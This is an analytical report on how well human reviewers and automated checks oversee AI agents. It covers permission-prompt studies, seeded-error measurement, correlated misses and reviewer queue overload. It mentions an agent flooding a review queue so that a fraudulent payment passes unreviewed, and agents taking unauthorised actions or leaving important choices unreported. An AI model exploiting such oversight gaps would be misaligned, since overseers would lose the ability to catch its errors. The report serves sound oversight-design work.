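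Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that takes the reviewer's errors into account. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Madras and colleagues introduced the problem by including the human expert's decisions in the objective that the system minimises. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to learn a rule for deferring from examples of the expert's decisions. Their method trains a classifier that makes predictions together with a "rejector" that decides which cases go to the expert. Because the number of errors is hard to minimise directly, they use a substitute objective that is easier to optimise and that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, leads to the same best rule.

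A company that buys an agent usually can't retrain it, but it can train the part that decides who handles a case. Later work extends this method to several experts, so an invoice company could send tax questions to a specialist and everything else to a clerk.

Learning to defer relies on records of how well reviewers do on each kind of case, and on future reviewers performing like past ones. If past reviewers worked alone but future ones see the agent's answer first, the records may not apply. Ordinary review logs are also a poor source, because a company that has only checked doubtful invoices doesn't know how well its reviewers do on the rest. To find out, it has to send them some invoices at random, including ones on which the agent was confident.

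## How often human reviewers catch errors

In the invoice example, the reviewer fixes 89% of the agent's errors. If the reviewer fixes only 30%, and still spoils 1% of correct invoices, reviewing the low and middling groups gives a reliability of 94.5% instead of 98.6%. Reviewing all 1,000 invoices gives 94.0%, so no confidence threshold reaches the 97% target.

An approval gate stops only the dangerous actions that reviewers catch, however many prompts they answer. When researchers planted errors in the work of language models, people caught between 14% and about 60% of them. If 100 of 10,000 actions are dangerous and reviewers catch 14% of the dangerous ones, the other 86 still run with a person's approval.

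### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the largest of these studies in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

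Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The 95% confidence interval for the testers' refusal rate is about 12% to 16%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic gives only these rounded figures, without the number of testers behind each. Each session contained one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, not from the same people as they tired. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were also the ones who clicked fastest, fatigue explains only part of the drop.

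Anthropic commissioned the study and used it to justify a change to its own product. The testers had no project to protect, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. But knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful, and a dangerous command in real work may look less alarming than the ones in the test. The rate for working developers could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

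The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests for approval don't lead to safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands. Auto mode let through most of the unauthorised actions on the deliberately ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues used.

### What approval rates reveal

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through without reading, which may be true, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to show it. If 3% of prompts deserve a refusal, a reviewer who catches all of them approves 97% of prompts, but so does someone who refuses 3% at random and catches only 3% of the bad ones. A high approval rate doesn't show that users trust the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

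Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they look at plans more closely, but a plan also contains more to object to. If a plan covers 16 actions and users object to each with an independent probability of 3%, they reject $1 - 0.97^{16} = 39\%$ of plans without being any more careful. Some rejections probably also reflect a preference for another approach rather than concern about danger.

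A change in the approval rate over time is more informative, though still ambiguous. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code changes by AI agents in public software projects, using 11,429 reviews from 2025. Between the early and late halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviewers' experience. The agents' code changes didn't get smaller over the period, and the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell.

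Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload explains this better than justified trust, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. Better code would also produce this pattern, because reviewers have less to comment on when they find nothing wrong. The study has no measure of code quality, as they acknowledge, and all the agents received updates during 2025. Only 52% of the reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so.

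### Confident reviewers and silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed in more detail how reviewers miss errors. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to do them. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code that visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and code with a silent defect in the other two. The code with a silent defect passed the checks but violated a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

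Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded, so an organisation can't rely on a reviewer's confidence to decide which reviews to repeat. Time spent on the task was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although part of the difference may be time spent on the repair.

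In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the required checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code, so skipped reviews don't explain most of the failures. But many of these extra checks couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could rerun the supplied example without noticing the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should then be zero.

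Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the reviews failed. Participants examined a risk specific to the task in 40 cases, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They understood that evidence in 30 cases and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test. More reviews failed before anyone had seen evidence of a problem than at any later step.

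More skilled programmers did better. Those who called themselves advanced fixed 57% of their silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

These were short laboratory tasks, and the rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Reviewers also rely on superficial checks outside this laboratory. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers found unfamiliar agent code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct.

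### Physicians and everyday users

In a similar test in 2025, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review the messages. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, whether the draft said something false or left something out.

People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who approved every action separately blocked about 60% of the seven. In another group, a model reviewed the actions automatically and stopped about 54% of the seven, so the human reviewers here did at least as well as the automated one.

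| Study | Reviewers | Errors to find | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid testers | One dangerous command per session | 14% |
| Biro and colleagues | Physicians | Errors in drafted messages to patients | 25–33% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Python programmers | Silent defects in short programs | 39% |
| Yan | People without a software background | Seven excessive actions out of 18 | 60% |

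The studies used different tasks, and in Yan's study the errors were common and the session was short, so the results are not evidence that laypeople review better than physicians.

### Why reviewers miss errors

One cause of missed errors is automation bias, which Article 14 requires overseers to be aware of. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians received incorrect recommendations from a language model. Their accuracy fell by 14 to 18 percentage points, despite 20 hours of AI literacy training. Warning overseers that the machine can be wrong is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent this.

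Reviewers also miss errors because people find it hard to stay vigilant when nothing seems to go wrong. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the effect may be much smaller than it looks, and overall participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure. Still, the result fits the lower catch rate after 50 prompts in Anthropic's study and older research on automation. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in.

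Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and Wolfe and colleagues described it in 2005 for people searching images. One likely reason is that people stop searching sooner when they don't expect to find anything.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) used a simulation to test whether language models reviewing drafts check less when they expect fewer errors. Of the drafts, 30% contained a wrong figure. When the reviewers knew this, they always looked something up, and no wrong figure reached the client. When told that the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the drafts went out with a wrong figure. Reviewers always corrected the error when they looked up a line that exposed it, so errors got through only when they did not look up such a line. People may react differently to a stated error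 rate, but their incentive is similar. If a check takes 20 minutes and an error takes ten hours to repair, checking saves time on average at an error rate of 30% but not at 3%.

Real error rates are often so low that checking each item seems pointless. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research in which clinical summaries written by language models contained invented material in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. A reviewer looking for invented material would see about 67 clean items for every bad one.

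Improving an agent can therefore lower the share of its errors that reviewers catch. Suppose an agent errs in 10% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, so 4% of cases end up wrong. A new version errs in only 1% of cases, but reviewers catch just 20% of those errors, so 0.8% of cases end up wrong. The final error rate falls fivefold, although the agent's own error rate fell tenfold. A company that assumed the old catch rate would expect 0.4%, half the true rate.

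### Showing the reviewer evidence

Some approval prompts lack the information a reviewer needs to decide. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 of 290 user reports involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on files.

In the study of silent defects, when participants had produced evidence of the defect, they fixed it in 26 of 35 cases (74%), compared with 39% overall. If the system had shown that evidence to everyone, the overall rate might have been closer to 74%. This is probably optimistic, because the people who devised a revealing test already understood the task better than the others.

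Evidence of an agent's error is often available before the run fails. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 60 of those, an agent had received that evidence but did nothing with it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) sets out a benchmark for monitors that would find this kind of evidence. A monitor has to identify important choices the agent didn't report and locate evidence that lets the user verify them.

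More information doesn't automatically improve review, since someone has to read it. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier. In the strongest direct test so far, by Wu and colleagues, the approver was a model. When it received a short report of a command's effects, it blocked fewer safe commands and let less harm through. Repeating the test with human approvers would show whether they benefit as much.

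### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

A reviewer who hasn't seen the agent's answer can't be swayed by it. Amoei and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the model's output, and that hospitals treat disagreement between the two as a warning. A clinician's answer can also influence the model's. In one trial they cite, the model's list included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases when the model answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. This comparison is based on 58 cases chosen after the trial.

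The evidence that reviewers catch more errors when they judge a case before seeing the AI's answer is mostly indirect. It comes from the harm that wrong suggestions do to reviewers' judgment. Milder interventions have had mixed results. A 2014 trial with medical students found that cognitive forcing, which prompts people to question their first impression, didn't reduce diagnostic errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025) concludes that it is hard to help people judge an AI's output when they know it is usually right.

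Judging first also takes a lot of time, because the reviewer does the work again. That may be acceptable for a diagnosis or an invoice, but not for a program that took an agent three hours to write. To save time, the reviewer could judge only the details most likely to be wrong. An accountant could read the total and the tax rate from the invoice before seeing the agent's entry. A programmer could write one test the code must pass, which would address the problem of generic checks in the Python study.

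### Fewer and larger decisions

If attention declines with every prompt, a reviewer who is asked less often may catch more dangerous actions. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a session, ten of them dangerous, and the reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the reviewer sees every action and the dangerous ones are evenly spread, they catch $5 \times 0.17 + 5 \times 0.05 = 1.1$ on average. If a routing signal instead selects 20 actions that include eight of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches $8 \times 0.17 = 1.36$ on average, even though two dangerous actions run without review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and also finds that sending more actions to a person can make the system less safe. Both calculations depend on how quickly attention declines, which an organisation would have to measure.

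Reducing the number of prompts doesn't by itself help reviewers catch more errors. In Yan's study, one group set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group's rate of blocking overreach was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked about every action. The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the excessive actions still came back to them as prompts. These were no easier to judge, and the participants approved most of them. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran.

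An organisation can also combine many small decisions into one larger one, such as a plan. Users seem to like this. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 11 preferred to check in at key milestones. But neither this preference nor the 39% rejection rate for plans shows that people catch more errors this way. Reviewing a plan also can't reveal mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out.

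Other proposals are meant to keep reviewers alert. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests rotating people between tasks, dividing long supervision into shifts and flagging low-quality approvals. Yu and colleagues suggest that a second person inspect the work after the same reviewer has given a long run of approvals. These measures fit the evidence on vigilance, but neither paper tests them.

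### When two miss rates can be multiplied

As with the two people who must confirm a biometric match, the gain from a second reviewer depends on whether both make the same mistakes. In general,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

Multiplying the two miss rates is valid only if the reviewers' misses are independent, meaning that the second reviewer is equally likely to miss an error whether or not the first one caught it.

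Multiplying two reviewers' miss rates can underestimate how many errors get past both, even when the reviewers never communicate. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer independently misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. Each reviewer then misses 40% of all errors. Both miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, so 25% of all errors get past both, compared with the $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$ that multiplying the overall miss rates gives.

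Amoei and colleagues point to a classic 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In breast screening, the lesions that radiologists find difficult also tend to be difficult for AI.

Anthropic's experiment shows the same pattern. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed.

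| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If the testers and auto mode had missed commands independently, about 100 commands would have got past both, but 110 did. Adding these testers to auto mode would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. With independent misses, it would have risen to 90.5%.

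Assuming that two checks err independently leads to a larger error when both checks are good. In a hypothetical audit by Amoei and colleagues, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of 1,000 cases and a model is wrong in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many.

To measure how often both checks fail on the same case, they propose that a hospital have clinicians and the model judge the same cases separately, then count the cases both get wrong. They suggest rejecting a pair that fails together more than 1.2 times as often as independence predicts. This test needs many cases. At the error rates in the example, a pair with truly independent errors would clearly pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. An organisation that can't run an audit that large should treat the product of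 the two miss rates as an optimistic estimate of the combined miss rate. If the checks don't influence each other, it can safely assume that together they miss no more than the better one misses alone.

Checks often influence each other. *Flow-by-Flow* mentions a court filing that cited non-existent cases. The lawyer who filed it missed them, and so did the trial court, which relied on them in an order that an appeal court later set aside. Each reviewer may have assumed that someone else had checked. The second reviewer should therefore work without seeing the first one's decision. It also helps if the two checks use different information. A person and a model may complement each other better than two models do. On 2,133 medical cases, Zöller and colleagues found that physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than one model's errors differed from another's.

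### An automated check before the human one

If an automated check blocks dangerous actions itself instead of passing its findings to a person, the errors left for the person are rarer and probably harder to spot. For example, if 1% of commands are dangerous and auto mode stops 89% of those, about one in 900 of the remaining commands is dangerous. The 5.2% catch rate on commands that auto mode allowed may be too high for this setup, because the testers didn't know a classifier had already approved the commands.

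*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with a language model's review in front of them. They found more minor problems, but no more of the severe ones. They also took as long as before and were no more confident. The automated review had drawn their attention to whatever it mentioned. An organisation could try showing such findings only after the person has finished a first pass, though this would make the review longer.

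### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

An organisation can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by adding known errors to the review queue. Ordinary review records aren't enough, because they don't show the errors that reviewers miss. The invoice company might change the tax rate in 100 correct entries and count how many its reviewers notice. If they notice 60, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 69%. The company must keep a list of the changed entries so that it can remove the 40 missed errors before the payment run.

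The result applies only to errors like the seeded ones. Suppose half of the seeded errors are wrong totals, of which reviewers catch 90%, and half are wrong tax rates, of which they catch 30%. The measured catch rate is 60%. If 80% of the agent's real errors are wrong tax rates and the rest are wrong totals, the catch rate in practice is $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 42\%$. The company should therefore base the seeds on real errors and weight the results by how often each kind occurs.

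Artificial errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Counting the Bandages* cites a 2026 paper in which Kumar and colleagues warn that tests with planted errors can overstate how many errors reviewers catch. The simulation was supposed to compare artificial errors with natural ones, but the model that wrote the drafts made no natural errors in 140 attempts. A company with a very accurate agent will also have too few natural errors for this comparison.

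Seeding also makes errors more common, which can raise the catch rate it is supposed to measure. If ten of a month's 1,000 invoices contain a real error, adding 100 invoices with seeded errors raises the error rate from 1% to 10%. Adding only ten a month raises it to about 2%. After a year, the company has 120 results, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

Reviewers may change their behaviour once they know about the seeded errors. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their solutions had done. Their checks were better aimed but no more frequent. Practice may account for some of the improvement. Still, feedback on seeded errors could be a useful remedy, as long as the company doesn't assume that the higher rate will last when the seeding stops.

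A company that doesn't want to plant errors can have two people review the same work separately and compare what they find. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ errors, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is $n_1 n_2 / m$. This method, which ecologists use to count animals, also assumes independence. Applied to Anthropic's experiment, it gives $937 \times 143 / 137 = 978$ dangerous commands. Auto mode and the testers together found 943, so the estimate implies that both missed 35, when the real number was 110.

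## How much review people can do, and what it costs

Under its policy, the invoice company sends 400 of every 1,000 invoices to a person. It needs enough reviewers to check those 400 as carefully as reviewers did when the company measured their accuracy.

### From a review rate to a number of reviewers

Suppose the agent processes 1,000 invoices every working day and a review takes 3 minutes. The 400 reviews then take 20 hours. A full-time reviewer might have six hours a day for reviewing, after breaks, meetings and questions from suppliers. The company wants reviewers to be busy for at most 80% of those hours so that the queue stays short. The number it needs is

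$$\frac{400 \times 3 \text{ minutes}}{6 \times 60 \text{ minutes} \times 0.8} = 4.2$$

It therefore hires five, who are busy 67% of the time. Four would be busy 83% of the time.

If each reviewer costs 320 euros for an eight-hour day, five cost 1,600 euros a day, or 4 euros per review. Only half of that pays for the three minutes spent on the invoice, and the rest pays for time reviewers spend not reviewing.

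Staffing costs rise in steps. Four reviewers can handle 384 invoices a day within the 80% limit, so cutting reviews from 400 to 390 a day saves nothing, while cutting them to 384 saves 320 euros a day. The more precise policy, with 217 reviews, needs only three reviewers. The steps matter less if reviewers have other useful work when the queue is empty.

The same calculation gives a limit on the agent's output. Five reviewers can check 480 invoices a day within the 80% limit. At a review rate of 40%, the agent can process at most 1,200 invoices a day, however fast it runs. At 21.7%, it can process about 2,200.

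### The share of running costs that goes to people

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) puts human oversight at 70–75% of the variable running costs of an agent that does a customer service task in banking. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, often account for only 20–25%. For customer onboarding at a bank, McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10–20% of an agent's runs.

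At the midpoints of these ranges, halving the cost of oversight would cut variable costs by about 36%, compared with about 11% for halving the price of tokens. McKinsey therefore advises companies to redesign workflows so that fewer cases need a person and each review is simpler, rather than focus on model choice.

These figures are rough. McKinsey doesn't explain how it arrived at the shares or how many banks they cover, and the shares leave out fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. They also don't measure the quality of the review, since a bank could spend 75% of its variable costs on reviewers who approve everything.

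### Why queues grow sharply near full use

It may seem wasteful to keep reviewers idle for a fifth of their time. The reason comes from queueing theory, which Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply to people who review AI output. If cases arrive at random and one reviewer handles them, the average wait before a review starts is

$$W = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta} \cdot \frac{1+v^2}{2} \cdot \tau$$

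Here $\beta$ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, $\tau$ is the average review time, and $v^2$ measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). A typical value is $v^2 = 1$, for example when nine reviews in ten take 2 minutes and the tenth takes 12. At $v^2 = 1$, the average wait is $4\tau$ when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and $19\tau$ at 95%.

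The table below shows average waits in minutes for 3-minute reviews. The last column uses the standard formula for several reviewers sharing one queue, with exponentially distributed review times.

| Share of time busy | One reviewer | Five reviewers, one queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 12 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 27 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 57 | 10.5 |

Waits grow this fast because a reviewer can't save idle time for later. When several invoices arrive together, the reviewer can work through the backlog only in time that new arrivals don't fill, and at 95% use there is a quarter as much of that time as at 80%. Sharing a queue shortens waits a lot, because an invoice waits only when all five reviewers are busy, but the wait still grows about sixfold as use rises from 80% to 95%.

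An hour's wait matters much more at an approval gate than for an invoice due next week. A supply-chain run in Luo and Leon-Garcia's prototype pauses 9.3 times on average. With one reviewer and 3-minute reviews, the run would spend nearly two hours waiting if the reviewer were busy 80% of the time, and almost nine hours at 95%.

The formula also shows that AI can lengthen a queue while reducing the average work per case. In an example by Bartolucci and Vivo, a person needs one hour to do a task by hand. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but in 15% of drafts the person misses an error that later causes more than two hours of extra work on average. With AI, a task takes 0.85 hours on average, but the time varies much more. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the wait is 42 minutes with AI and 33 minutes without. AI shortens the wait only when tasks arrive faster than about three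 every four hours, because the team working by hand is then close to its limit. A company that plans its staffing from the time per review alone would miss the extra work caused by undetected errors.

### How load lowers the review success rate

Reviewers with too much work can let the queue grow or check each case more quickly. Faster checking lowers the review success rate $h$, so a policy that met its target in testing may no longer meet it.

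Take the invoice reviewer who fixes 89% of errors and spoils 1% of correct invoices. With the low and middling groups under review, the policy needs $h$ to be at least 93.25%, which this reviewer achieves as long as they fix at least 66% of errors. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that each extra minute of checking finds a constant share of the errors that remain, apart from some that no amount of checking would find. If this reviewer could eventually find every error, and 3 minutes are enough to find 89%, the effect of a growing workload on the same five people would be:

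| Invoices per day | Minutes per review | Errors fixed | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 89% | 98.6% |
| 2,000 | 1.8 | 73% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 1.2 | 59% | 96.5% |

At 3,000 invoices a day the policy misses its 97% target, although the agent, the threshold and the review rate are unchanged. The true relationship between time and accuracy may be quite different from the one assumed here, and the calculation leaves out fatigue, which lowered the catch rate in the experiments on permission prompts.

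A busy reviewer may also skip some checks entirely. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer who weighs the cost of errors against the cost of delay checks a draft only if its probability of error exceeds

$$\pi^* = \frac{\theta}{\kappa K}$$

where $\theta$ is the cost that a unit of review time imposes on everything else in the queue, $\kappa$ is how quickly the reviewer finds errors, and $K$ is the cost of an error that escapes. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common, so reviews take longer and the queue grows. The threshold rises from 10.6% to 32.9%, and the reviewer now passes drafts with a 30% chance of error without checking them.

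Under a reliability target, the organisation has already decided how many errors it accepts. A reviewer who quietly raises the threshold is therefore changing the policy, even though doing so would be rational for someone minimising total cost.

### A company that doubled its output per developer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best field evidence on review under load. It studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests each produced. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

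The study estimated the effect of AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Developers started at different times, which helps separate the effect of AI from changes that affected the whole company.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. In the main estimate, AI use accounts for a factor of 1.46, though the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Reviewers have to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause.

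Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to cover. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total also grew, the number without human review rose about ninefold. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%.

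The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This would happen if people had a fixed amount of time for careful review and approved the rest quickly, though the number of comments is only a rough measure of attention.

Delays followed a similar course. The slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge at the peak in 2025. The overall figure fell in 2026 because the company sent less work to human reviewers. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the figure peaked at 114 hours and was still 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase.

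He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and AI-authored pull requests were about as likely to merge as others. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored pull request merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

However, these measures can't show whether review still worked. Reviewers who approve everything would also produce a high merge rate. A reversal happens only after somebody notices a problem, and neither measure covers incidents, hidden defects or code that is hard to maintain. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests in the same model. Without the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones.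 The flat reversal rate might also mean that the reviews people dropped had never caught much.

The case also shows that oversight isn't always the largest running cost. Spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, the spending per pull request would pay for about 12 minutes of review.

Other software projects have kept more human review. Across 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that humans kept reviewing about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Human comments per thousand lines of code declined, which suggests less attention to each line. In open-source projects, *3100 Opinions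 on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median project merged almost nothing without review. Among projects that did skip reviews, agents' work went unreviewed at a rate of 69% for tests and 25% for bug fixes, so maintainers seem to be choosing by risk, which is closer to a deliberate policy than approving whatever is left at the end of the day.

### What to do when the queue overflows

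If more work arrives than reviewers can handle, the difference carries over to the next day. *Flow-by-Flow* writes this as

$$Q_{t+1} = \max(0,\; Q_t + A_t - K)$$

where $Q_t$ is the backlog in hours of review, $A_t$ is the new work and $K$ is now the daily capacity. The five invoice reviewers can work 30 hours a day between them. If 33 hours of work arrive each day for ten days, the backlog reaches 30 hours. Once arrivals return to the usual 20 hours, the reviewers need another three days to clear it.

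The company can slow the agents, which stops the backlog from growing and keeps the policy intact but reduces output. Adding reviewers preserves output, but only people who already know the work can help at short notice, and the company should measure their success rate too. The company can also hold the work during a short peak, unless the success criterion includes a deadline, in which case an invoice that is correct but late may count as a failure.

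A system can also treat an expired request as refused. This is a sensible default at an approval gate because it prevents a dangerous action from running when reviewers are too busy to check it. But a refusal leaves the case unfinished. If reviewers get 96% of invoices right, the policy with 400 reviews exceeds its target by 11 correct invoices per 1,000, so it would miss the target if 12 requests expired and nobody picked those invoices up again. Expired requests therefore need to return to the queue or go to someone else.

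Approving requests automatically after a time limit may look better, since the agent is usually right. Let $v$ now be the share of review requests that time out and go through, and $q$ the agent's accuracy on them. Reliability becomes

$$R = c \cdot a + (1-c)\big[(1-v)h + v q\big]$$

The agent gets 82.5% of the 400 invoices right. If the timeouts are a random selection of these invoices, the policy misses its target once more than 20% of them time out. If the timeouts are all low-confidence invoices, which probably take longest to check, 43 are enough to miss the target. A policy with no margin misses it after the first few timeouts. As the load grows, $v$ approaches 1 and reliability approaches the agent's own 92.7%, so the company no longer has a guaranteed minimum reliability.

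Automatic approval is even worse for the limit on severe losses. If the queue is long enough, a fraudulent payment goes through unreviewed, and an agent can make the queue that long by accident if it sends hundreds of harmless requests. A refused invoice is more certain to count as a failure than an automatically approved one, but the company can still process it the next day, while it may not be able to recover a wrong payment.

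### Limits on each reviewer's load

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, proposes that organisations set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, per period and per level of risk. When the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers, and automatic approval isn't among the options.

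To see whether reviewers are near their limit, Reid and colleagues would track six indicators:

- the age of requests in the queue
- approvals per hour
- the time a reviewer spends on each request
- the share of requests that reviewers escalate
- the share of the agent's decisions that they override
- the share of seeded errors that they detect

The first three indicators measure load and speed, and should change before anyone notices more errors. Escalations and overrides are as ambiguous as approval rates. Only the last indicator measures accuracy directly, but it does so slowly if the company seeds few errors. The combination is useful because the company can respond to a fall in review time by seeding more errors.

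The report doesn't suggest a number for the limit, and any universal number would probably be wrong, since checking a tax rate and checking a loan application take very different amounts of time. An organisation can find its own limit by testing reviewers at several speeds. Similarly, Reid and colleagues suggest comparing what people catch at their normal workload with what they find in the same cases when they have enough time. In the invoice example, reliability falls below 97% when a check takes less than about 1.5 minutes, so the limit would be 40 reviews per hour of reviewing. A careful company would set it lower, because an average of 40 can include hours when reviewers rush.

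*Flow-by-Flow* gives each person who submits work an allowance, and anything beyond it must take a separate route that carries a cost. Within a company, a department whose agents send too many requests could pay for the extra review time. The separate route needs enough capacity of its own, or a second queue will form.

### Deferral rules that take the queue into account

A fixed confidence threshold sends reviewers too much work on busy days and too little on quiet ones. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this problem on social media, where reviewers are scarce. In 2023, Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month for each reviewer.

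Their rule compares two losses for each post. One is the expected harm from relying on the AI's decision for as long as people are likely to view the post. The other is the delay that one more review would cause, estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. A post goes to a person only if the first loss, suitably weighted, is larger. When the queue is short, people therefore also review posts on which the AI's confidence is fairly high. In simulations, the rule did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion.

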